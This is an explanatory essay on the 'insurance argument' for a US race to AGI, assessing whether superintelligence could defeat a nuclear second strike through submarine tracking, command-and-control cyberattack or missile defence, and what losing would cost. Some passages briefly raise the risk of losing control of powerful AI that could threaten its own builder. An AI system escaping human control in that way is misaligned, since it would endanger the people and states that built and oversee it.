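# Racing to AGI as insurance against the failure of nuclear deterrence

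## What is the insurance argument for racing to AGI?

The insurance argument for racing to AGI is that the United States should build vastly better artificial intelligence (AI) before China does, in case nuclear weapons can't protect a country against a rival that has it. For decades, nuclear weapons have limited what even a much stronger country can do to a rival that owns them, but nobody can be certain that they would still do so against a country with vastly better AI. People who make this argument accept that the American nuclear deterrent might well survive a Chinese lead. They think the outcome if it failed would be too bad to risk, just as homeowners insure houses that will most likely never burn.

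### AGI, ASI and racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures AGI against the most competent humans. The charter of the AI company OpenAI, as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between ASI and humans might resemble the one between humans and field mice.

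People usually speak of a race to AGI, but most of the military claims in this debate concern ASI. A feedback loop may link the two. AI that can do AI research would help to build a better successor, which would help to build a still better one. If the loop runs fast (an "intelligence explosion"), the first country to reach AGI will probably also reach ASI first. If it runs slowly, the country in second place has time to catch up. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing, adds that with AGI alone, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, whether or not it led in developing it.

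Racing means speeding up AI development to reach AGI or ASI before a rival, and being less cautious than one otherwise would be. A country can keep a general technological edge without racing. It can deny a rival advanced chips and use AI widely in its own industry, while still taking its time over the most powerful systems. A reason to want American AI to stay ahead is therefore not, by itself, a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that most American politicians wanted the edge, and that pursuing it need not include a race to ASI. The picture in 2026 is mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they also point out that his government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were racing.

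### Why a second strike protects the weaker side

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, called it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If two nuclear powers both have it, a first strike by either against the other would be suicidal. Deterrence therefore depends more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on how many a country owns. The United States spreads its warheads over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also move missiles by road on trucks. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie's conclusion in 1946 that the chief purpose of the American military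 had been to win wars, and from then on would have to be to avert them.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed with Lalwani, explained why this helps the weaker side. A contest between nuclear powers depends less on who has more weapons or a bigger economy than on who is more willing to risk escalation. States care most about their territory and the survival of their governments, so their nuclear threats are most believable on those matters, and a stronger rival has to stop pushing. By his figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet the United States has little ability to make Russia or North Korea give way on what they care about most. Deterrence leaves room for sanctions, threats and even war, but it limits what the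 stronger side can demand.

### The case for racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. Its owner could make decades of military progress in a few years, and "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". A country that fell behind could not make up for it elsewhere, as it could with stealth or hypersonic missiles.

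Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to gauge how much a technological lead could matter in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its forces were well entrenched and at least as numerous as the coalition's, but the coalition's technology was about 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, and that a few months might be enough in a very rapid intelligence explosion.

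Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison alone does not cover a nuclear-armed adversary. But Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner find and destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary could use them. He writes that "we risk it all" if the democracies lose the race, and he thinks China could win it by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories.

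Five months later, an official body endorsed the idea. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The top one, as MeriTalk reported, was to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This goes well beyond maintaining a lead. The Commission defined AGI demandingly, as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain. It also wanted the executive branch to have broad multiyear contracting authority, with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to the online discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024).

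The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the Commission for citing nothing to support its claims about the Chinese government's intention to develop AGI for a decisive advantage, according to Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis. But the political mood did not depend on such evidence. *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (Axios, 2025) described a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China.

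### The objection from deterrence

Aschenbrenner's case depends heavily on his claims about nuclear forces. Katzke and Futerman make this dependence explicit. To give its first developer a decisive military advantage, they say, superintelligence would have to produce a leap in military capability too sudden for rivals to match or stop, and it would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Without the second condition, the winner of the race would be richer and better armed, but the loser could still destroy its cities.

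Winter-Levy and Lalwani press this point in the 80,000 Hours interview. They argue that as long as deterrence holds, AI may bring very large economic and military gains without letting one nuclear state dominate another. They also think a disarming strike would remain extremely hard to carry out. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon goes further, arguing that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a deterrent and that even ASI would struggle to overcome them.

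If they are right, China's and America's nuclear deterrents would each survive the other country's victory in the race to AGI. The United States would then gain less by winning and lose less by coming second. Only the smaller loss matters for the insurance argument, which is about how bad it would be to come second.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy both accept that the calculation could change if AI went from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, because a threatened state might then have no time to adapt. Lalwani says governments should take this possibility seriously even if they think it improbable, and the insurance reply starts from that admission.

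### The insurance reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to stating the reply outright. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, considers the objection that a country facing conquest by AI-controlled weapons could threaten a nuclear response. Amodei is not sure that the threat would work against a state with what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He lists ways such a state might defeat it, such as tracking submarines or hacking the satellites that detect launches. He grants that all of them may be infeasible, but still concludes that "it seems too high stakes to take a risk".

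Amodei adds that intact nuclear weapons might not be enough to deter an attacker. An attacker with a huge swarm of drones could bet that the defender won't retaliate, because it is unclear whether any leader would start a nuclear war over an attack worse than a conventional one but less severe than a nuclear one. An attacker might also use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without any clear moment when retaliation made sense. So deterrence can fail even if a state keeps its second-strike weapons, if its threat to use them is empty.

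Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear deterrent, while Amodei thinks only that nobody can rule it out. Amodei's weaker claim makes the case for racing much harder to refute, because it is no longer enough to argue that deterrence will probably hold. But it also weakens the case, because the benefit of winning now has to be multiplied by the chance that the deterrent would otherwise have failed, which may be small. Most of the dangers of racing can't be discounted this way, because they don't depend on whether the deterrent would have held.

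Amodei reasons similarly about engineered organisms, saying that obscure and seemingly unlikely risks deserve serious attention because the consequences would be so large. But there he recommends safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic genes. Many people fear that a race to superintelligence, unlike gene screening, will end in catastrophe. Nor does Amodei recommend racing without restraint, and his position differs considerably from the Commission's. He wants to deny China chips and chip-making tools, and to let the democracies use part of the resulting lead to build powerful AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably.

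### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the insurance argument in full, and Amodei does not use the word "insurance" in the passage on deterrence. The version below is a reconstruction that takes the uncertainty about deterrence from Amodei and the stakes from both Amodei and Aschenbrenner. The need to count the dangers of racing itself comes from two critical texts, *The Manhattan Trap* and Mateusz's analysis. Mateusz separates the claim that AI could give a state world dominance from the claim that racing for it is America's best bet once other countries react.

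1. If a rival reached AGI first, there is a real chance that the American nuclear deterrent would fail.
2. If it failed, being second would be catastrophic.
3. Racing lowers the chance that the United States comes second.
4. The risks that racing adds are smaller than the risk it removes.

Therefore the United States should race.

The easiest of these claims to defend is that deterrence might fail. OpenAI offers a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would then make its first deployment when science was already fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the vessel's service life. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why confidence that submarines can stay hidden may not last. However, the word "real" is too vague to settle whether racing is justified, because it could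 describe a chance of one in three or one in a thousand. Which of those would justify racing depends on a break-even calculation that Amodei does not attempt.

The catastrophe Aschenbrenner describes is a dictator whose perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police permanently prevent coups and revolts. Amodei fears a global totalitarian dictatorship. Both have in mind something close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Winter-Levy is less sure. He says leaders know what a nuclear war looks like, but there is huge uncertainty about life in a world where another state has won, including whether it would really be so bad.

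Whether racing lowers the chance of coming second depends on what China does. Mateusz observes that advocates of racing commonly say China will race regardless. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, judging by its public statements and behaviour, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if talk of a race takes hold. If China is not racing, an American race to AGI would remove little risk and could create new risk.

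Someone can accept everything up to this point and still reject racing, because the risks still have to be compared. Katzke and Futerman argue that the comparison goes against racing because of the argument's own assumption about how powerful AI would be. AI strong enough to overcome a superpower's armed forces would also be strong enough to threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. A rival who believed AI could become that strong would have grounds to attack before it was finished. The few people in charge of it could also end democracy at home.

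### What would make racing insurance?

Fire insurance pays out when the house burns, its premium is bounded and small relative to the value of the house, and buying it does not make a fire more likely. Racing to AGI has to meet the same three conditions for the insurance comparison to justify it. A willingness to act on a small probability is not enough. Later sections test each condition.

Fire insurance pays out whenever there is a fire, but racing to AGI protects a country only if it wins. A country that races and comes second has taken all the risks of racing and gets no protection. Winning must also protect against the specific harm, so an American superintelligence would have to keep the nuclear deterrent working against a Chinese one that arrived later, or stop China from building or using one.

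The added risk of war or of losing control of AI is probably a larger part of the premium than the money spent on racing. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who thought that way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. With a risk that high, racing could itself destroy what the insurance is meant to protect.

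Unlike buying fire insurance, racing to AGI could make the loss it insures against more likely, because China can respond. Mateusz thinks the Commission's programme might start the arms race that the Commission claimed to be responding to. Katzke and Futerman describe a more violent response, in which a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its own deterrent attacks American data centres and chip plants while it still can.

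## How likely is it that AGI would defeat a nuclear second strike?

The insurance argument depends on a real chance that a Chinese lead in AGI would defeat the American nuclear deterrent. Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a country could defeat a rival's deterrent in three ways. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect attacks and carry launch orders. Or it could build missile defences that stop the retaliation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably survive all three, mainly because the threatened country can respond.

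Most writers on this question ask whether the United States could disarm China or Russia. The insurance argument depends on whether either country could disarm the United States, and the evidence doesn't transfer perfectly. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than either rival. It also has no nuclear missiles on trucks. The American deterrent therefore depends mainly on whether China could find American submarines.

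### Finding and destroying the weapons

A splendid first strike has to be almost perfect. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a country that misses even one could lose its cities. If ten American submarines are at sea and China has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, the chance is about 90 per cent. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because a flaw in the tracking software or a breakthrough in sensing could change the odds for every submarine at once.

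Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Navies mostly have to listen for them, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy described how AI might help find them by combining many signals that are too weak to be useful alone. These include sonar readings, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and faint surface wakes that satellite radar might pick up. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* adds that AI might eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and follow submarines on patrol.

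The defender can make its submarines harder to find by jamming or sabotaging sensors, or by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, for two reasons. Algorithms can extract only so much from noisy and deceptive data, and a sonar operator who wants to miss fewer submarines has to accept more false alarms. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean, so countries will probably be able to use them to protect their own submarines before they can use them to find an enemy's.

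Stefanick's second reason applies best to China and Russia, which keep their submarines in defended waters close to shore. American submarines roam tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, and the United States relies on that area being impractical to search. This is a strong position today, but if AI made searching the open ocean practical, the United States would lose more than China or Russia would.

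Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, thinks such a breakthrough is very unlikely in the coming decades. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve detection. He expects even those gains to be incremental. His conclusion covers fleets that are survivable now, which may not include every country's. Submarines may also be getting harder to detect as the ocean warms. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

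Others disagree. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that widespread sensors and big-data analysis were making retaliatory forces vulnerable, possibly including submarines. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, goes further and suggests that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Chinese articles claim that an AI-assisted detection system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. But according to Asia Times, two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, caution that the system would need several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds.

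On balance, submarines look safe against the sensors that people know how to build. This is less reassuring when the threat is AGI, which might invent a way to detect them that neither Stefanick nor Sanchez could assess.

Mobile missile launchers matter more for China's deterrent than for America's. They survive by hiding under netting, in tunnels or under bridges, and moving in short bursts at night or under cloud. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. AI trained on pictures of the launchers could sort through this data quickly and shrink the area that an attacker would have to bombard with nuclear warheads. Lalwani cited work by Thomas MacDonald, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, on cheap ways to respond. Even without AI as good as the attacker's, the defender can cover roads with netting,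 build decoy trucks, or destroy satellites in a crisis to open gaps in the attacker's coverage.

Missile silos can't be hidden, so the missiles in them survive only if the attacker lacks the accuracy for a near-direct hit or the defender launches them before the attack arrives. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the warning time could become too short for such a launch. A submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he estimates that leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. He thinks a surprise attack would be easiest in peacetime, when bombers are at their airfields and most submarines are in port. If he is right, a country might have only its few submarines at sea left to retaliate with.

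### A plan nobody can test

Fearon gives one of the fullest arguments that such an attack would be too risky, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even an attacker with superb AI for analysing sensor data would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, each involving sensors, missiles, software or people, and could never rehearse the whole attack against the real target. Simulations would rest on assumptions about things the attacker can't observe. AI might improve the simulations, but nobody could tell whether it had. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

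Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND, whose work Fearon draws on, goes further. He argues that combining data from many sensors may be computationally intractable, meaning no feasible computer could do it in a useful time. The defender could also make the problem harder by adding decoys and using AI to design better deception. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Intractability results often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so they do not rule out a good enough approximation. But a defender with plenty of decoys can at least push the attacker towards the hard cases.

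The lack of testing protects a country only if its rival's leaders are cautious. A leader who trusted a simulation too much might attack anyway. Even if the defender's weapons survived, deterrence would have failed, and both countries would be in a nuclear war.

### Disabling command and control

An attacker might leave the weapons intact but stop anyone from ordering their use. American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars, and fixed and mobile command posts. AI might help an attacker track the mobile posts or target the satellites. It would add little against the deepest bunkers because they are so hard to destroy. Some lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

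Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a second strike, and the hardest to assess. AI could find software flaws that let an attacker blind early-warning systems or block launch orders. But countries defend their nuclear command networks more heavily than almost any others, with several backups that run on different software and frequencies. An attacker would probably also need to stay inside the network for a long time, and the victim might notice and assume that a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real system, so it would have to build a model of a network whose details are secret.

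Disconnecting the most important systems from outside networks, known as air-gapping, would remove many of these openings. Fearon also suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. But a country can't isolate everything, because some orders have to travel by radio, and AI is entering the system anyway. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to run throughout NC3 because it will greatly improve early warning, but that the president must still decide whether to launch. An attacker could also try to deceive any software that helps detect attacks.

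Killing a country's leaders or cutting them off from their forces might not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. The United States is more exposed in one respect, because as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that the United States could give launch authority to more people if AI made assassination easier, though that would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

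An attack on NC3 alone would therefore most likely delay retaliation, and the weapons would still be there when communications came back. But even a short delay could help an attacker who was also hunting submarines and mobile launchers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that otherwise expects AI to overturn much of the nuclear order, reaches the same conclusion, estimating that an attack on the leadership might suppress decisions for minutes or hours.

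### Stopping the retaliation

Missile defence would let an attacker launch an imperfect first strike and intercept the missiles fired in return. At present, this is close to impossible. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit what could be hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If the shots were independent, firing four at each warhead would give about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, but the United States would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads.

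AI could better predict where missiles are heading, distinguish warheads from decoys, and help design lighter and cheaper interceptors. Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough. The software would need reliable data on a rival's decoys, and the rival could hide that data or make its missile tests misleading. Decoys also usually cost much less than interceptors.

Pimpale's answer is to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles soon after launch. But the interceptors would keep moving relative to the ground, so only a few would be within range of a launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times that for a modern missile that accelerates faster. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors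 could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one place, and far fewer modern missiles. That would not stop a full American retaliation, but it might be enough if most of the American missiles had already been destroyed.

Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. He doubts that governments could keep these out when they can't keep out drugs. He concedes that AGI might be very good at detecting smuggling, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it had found every device.

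The routes can support one another, so a second strike is more likely to fail than it seems when each route is considered alone. Suppose an attack destroys 95 per cent of an arsenal of 1,000 warheads, and missile defence then stops 90 per cent of the remaining 50. Neither would be enough alone, but together they let only five warheads through. But a combined attack needs all its parts to work on the same day, and nobody can test the combination.

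### Is destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal worth anything?

Five warheads could still kill millions of people. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether that counts as a successful attack, a dispute Winter-Levy outlined for 80,000 Hours. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be almost pointless for the United States, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate it, and that trying to gain that ability would only frighten the other side. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a country able to limit the damage can make more believable threats.

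Technical evidence can't settle this dispute, because what counts as unacceptable damage depends on leaders and on what is at stake. The answer matters a great deal to the insurance argument. AGI would have to make a first strike almost perfect if deterrence holds until an attacker can destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons, but much less impressive technology would be enough if leaders would risk war when they could destroy 95 per cent of them. The American deterrent has to deter China's leaders, so American attitudes to losing a city are a poor guide to when it would fail. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to absorb losses, though this is speculation.

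### The case from falling costs

Pimpale makes the most detailed argument that deterrence could fail, and he doesn't assume superintelligence. He says an attacker must get round the defender's plans to launch on warning; destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos; intercept what survives; and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks these tasks have been too expensive on the necessary scale, but not physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford huge networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads, and he thinks deaths in the target country might fall from millions to tens of thousands.

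The main idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other side adds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the country building missiles wins. If interceptors fell to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the country building interceptors would win. But that would require a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Cheap decoys could then give the advantage back to the country building missiles.

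His evidence for the tenfold cut is also incomplete. It comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take 21 to 22 per cent. AI might automate most of both. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production, including materials and physical labour. If AI made all the research, development, administration and sales free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall only two- or threefold.

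Pimpale replies that bought-in parts also involve a lot of design work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Military equipment costs even more because of paperwork and security rules that AI could handle. These examples make a larger saving plausible, but they don't show that it would apply across a whole system of satellites and missiles. Pimpale also accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up development.

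Two other assumptions matter at least as much. The first is that satellites can detect submarines. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat from space-based sensors, and Pimpale's laser satellites would need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres below the surface. The second is that costs fall for the attacker but not for the defender. That could be true if China or the United States attacked Russia, which has little AI industry. It is much less likely between the United States and China, unless one gets far ahead. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads by about seven months and thinks this could easily reverse.

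Even so, his argument is a serious challenge to the view that deterrence is safe. Many of the defender's responses involve building more silos, submarines or launchers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also describes larger arsenals as a way to offset better tracking. If the attacker can cancel out each addition more cheaply than the defender can make it, these responses will keep the defender safe only temporarily.

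### How fast AI improves and how fast a rival can adapt

Both sides of this debate depend on the same comparison, which Winter-Levy describes as how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage against how fast threatened countries adapt. If the advantage arrives before the adaptation, a window of vulnerability opens, in which one side has a new capability that the other cannot yet counter. Suppose an attacker needs *A* years to turn a breakthrough into a working capability, and the defender takes *N* years to notice the breakthrough and *D* years to respond. A window opens if *A* is smaller than *N* + *D*, and it lasts *N* + *D* − *A* years. Pimpale estimates that *A* would be two to five years once a country had a large enough AI lead. If the defender took one year to notice and three to respond, a two-year programme would open a two-year window, while a five-year programme would open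 none.

The Cold War had partial windows of this kind. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But Winter-Levy says the American advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

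A fast takeoff, meaning an intelligence explosion that takes only weeks or months, would speed up an attacker's research more than the work that follows. The attacker would still have to build factories, launch satellites, train crews and rewrite military plans, and Fearon thinks these delays will nearly always separate an AI's idea from its use in war. The delays would shrink if AI also ran the factories, but a country would find it hard to hide that it was covering the ocean with sensors or filling orbit with interceptors.

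The most dangerous gains may therefore be in software. If China got better at analysing the satellite images and sonar recordings it already collected, the United States might see no change. In the terms above, *N* could become very large, and the United States might keep relying on submarines that China could already follow. However, software alone gives the attacker only the first part of a combined attack. Large missile defences would be visible, so an invisible window would matter only if the first strike could succeed almost by itself or if the attacker disguised the defences. Pimpale suggests that a country could pass off weapons in orbit as data centres.

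A deterrent is also more vulnerable the further its owner lags in AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States would "probably not" be able to overcome China's deterrent even if it won the race to AGI, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to strengthen its forces. Uncertainty about a first strike would give China time to create more uncertainty. The United States should be similarly protected if it came second, especially as it has more warheads than China and a better-developed mix of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. A small nuclear power without AI of its own would be in much more danger.

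### What can be said about the probability?

None of the writers discussed here gives a percentage chance that AGI would defeat a second strike, and their verbal judgements are about different questions. Sanchez's "highly unlikely" refers to submarines and known technologies. Fearon thinks it "not likely" that AGI, including superintelligence, could give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* has "low credence" in destroying the weapons without missile defence, but finds a combination of the two plausible. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. Pimpale argues that a successful attack could become feasible, not that it probably will.

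Unknown inventions are the hardest part to judge. Fearon complains that people who assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow are playing "Calvinball", a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. He points out that some limits would remain. For example, no AI could know in advance which plan of attack a general would choose by privately flipping a coin. He is right that unlimited speculation can't guide policy. But an invention isn't improbable just because nobody can describe it, and supporters of the insurance argument worry about exactly these unknown methods.

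If China reached AGI first, three things would have to be true for the American deterrent to fail through one of these routes. China's lead would have to be large enough that the United States could not adapt in time. The technology would have to work well enough to find the submarines and deal with any survivors. And the United States would have to fail to protect any other means of retaliation. If the chances of these were one in four, one in four and one in two, each assuming the ones before it, the overall chance would be about 3 per cent. If each were one in two, it would be about 12 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that moderate disagreements at each step can lead to very different overall probabilities. The calculation leaves out whether China would use the capability, and the gradual takeovers that Amodei worries about.

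AGI is more likely to defeat an American second strike if takeoff is fast, if China's lead is measured in years, if few American submarines are at sea, or if Chinese leaders would accept losing a few cities. It is less likely to do so if the United States is only months behind, or if China's preparations are large enough to see. Studies of today's submarines and sensors give good reason to think that the chance is low if AI advances gradually. They are much less informative about a fast takeoff, so a person's estimate will probably depend more on how likely they think a fast takeoff is than on what they believe about submarines.

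## What would losing the race cost, and would winning prevent it?

If China reached AGI first, the United States could end up in at least four positions. Its nuclear deterrent might hold. The deterrent might be weaker but still frightening. China might disarm the United States or force it to obey. Or China might get what it wanted by means that nuclear weapons can't deter. In the insurance argument, coming second is a catastrophe, but that is true only in the last two cases.

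### Four outcomes for the loser

If the United States lost the race but its deterrent held, it would still lose wealth and influence. The Modern War Institute article suggests that ASI could raise economic growth enough to transform the balance of power between countries. American nuclear weapons protect Hawaii more reliably than they protect allies in Asia, so a much stronger China might take over the American role there. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that losing the race is far less frightening if AI gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage. The winner then can't dominate everyone else, and the others may catch up, so the United States could recover from this kind of loss.

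A weakened deterrent would be more dangerous. If China could expect to destroy most but not all American warheads, an attack would still be extremely risky, but American leaders might give way more easily in a crisis. They would also have reason to disperse their weapons and let more officers launch them, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such measures make accidents more likely. The main harm would be a higher chance of nuclear war. China would face that risk too, which gives it a reason to be careful.

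If China disarmed the United States, it could become the only country with usable nuclear weapons. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, such a country might dictate terms to everyone else, demand tribute under threat of annihilation, or annex large parts of the world. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), compare the winner's superiority to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs.

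How bad this would be depends on what China's leaders wanted. After 1945, West Germany and Japan became prosperous democracies under occupation, while East Germany had four decades of dictatorship. Mateusz finds that the Chinese Communist Party seems mostly interested in specific applications of AI, and notes that wanting to lead in AI is not the same as wanting to rule the world. But the party might want more as it became more powerful. It also depends on how long the domination lasted. The East German government fell partly because its police and soldiers did not fire on the crowds in 1989. Aschenbrenner fears that robotic soldiers would fire, and that a dictatorship might then never end. If he is right, losing to a China with superintelligence would be much worse than losing an ordinary war.

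The outcome is hardest to judge if China bypasses the deterrent. James Fearon thinks AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, but in the collection by Kreps and colleagues he warns that it could undermine social cohesion and help more groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share Amodei's worry about drone swarms that do not cross a clear nuclear red line. Winter-Levy accepts that AI may create ways around nuclear weapons, but he says countries have had very mixed results, at best, when they used sanctions, cyberattacks or information operations to coerce nuclear-armed opponents.

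A bypass could therefore mean anything from more effective foreign propaganda to the gradual loss of self-government. Estimates of whether submarines would survive an attack don't cover these outcomes. Someone who puts the chance of a disarming strike at 3 per cent should put the chance of a catastrophic loss higher, although nobody has a good way to estimate how much higher.

### Would the winner use its advantage?

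Even a country that could dominate its rivals would have to decide to do it, and its rivals would have to give in. Some arguments for domination leave out these steps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race mathematically, assumes that an AGI race, unlike a nuclear standoff, involves no credible threat of a second strike, but whether that threat would remain is the most disputed question.

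The closest historical test is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The United States did not use those four years to disarm the Soviet Union or to stop its nuclear programme by force. According to Winter-Levy, this was because American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, did not want another war, and did not want the world to see them as the aggressor.

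This is weaker evidence than it looks. The American arsenal was small, and bombing Soviet cities might not have kept the Soviet army out of western Europe, so the United States probably had a much smaller advantage than Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give. Its leaders also had to answer to voters who had just been through a world war, while China's leaders would face different pressures.

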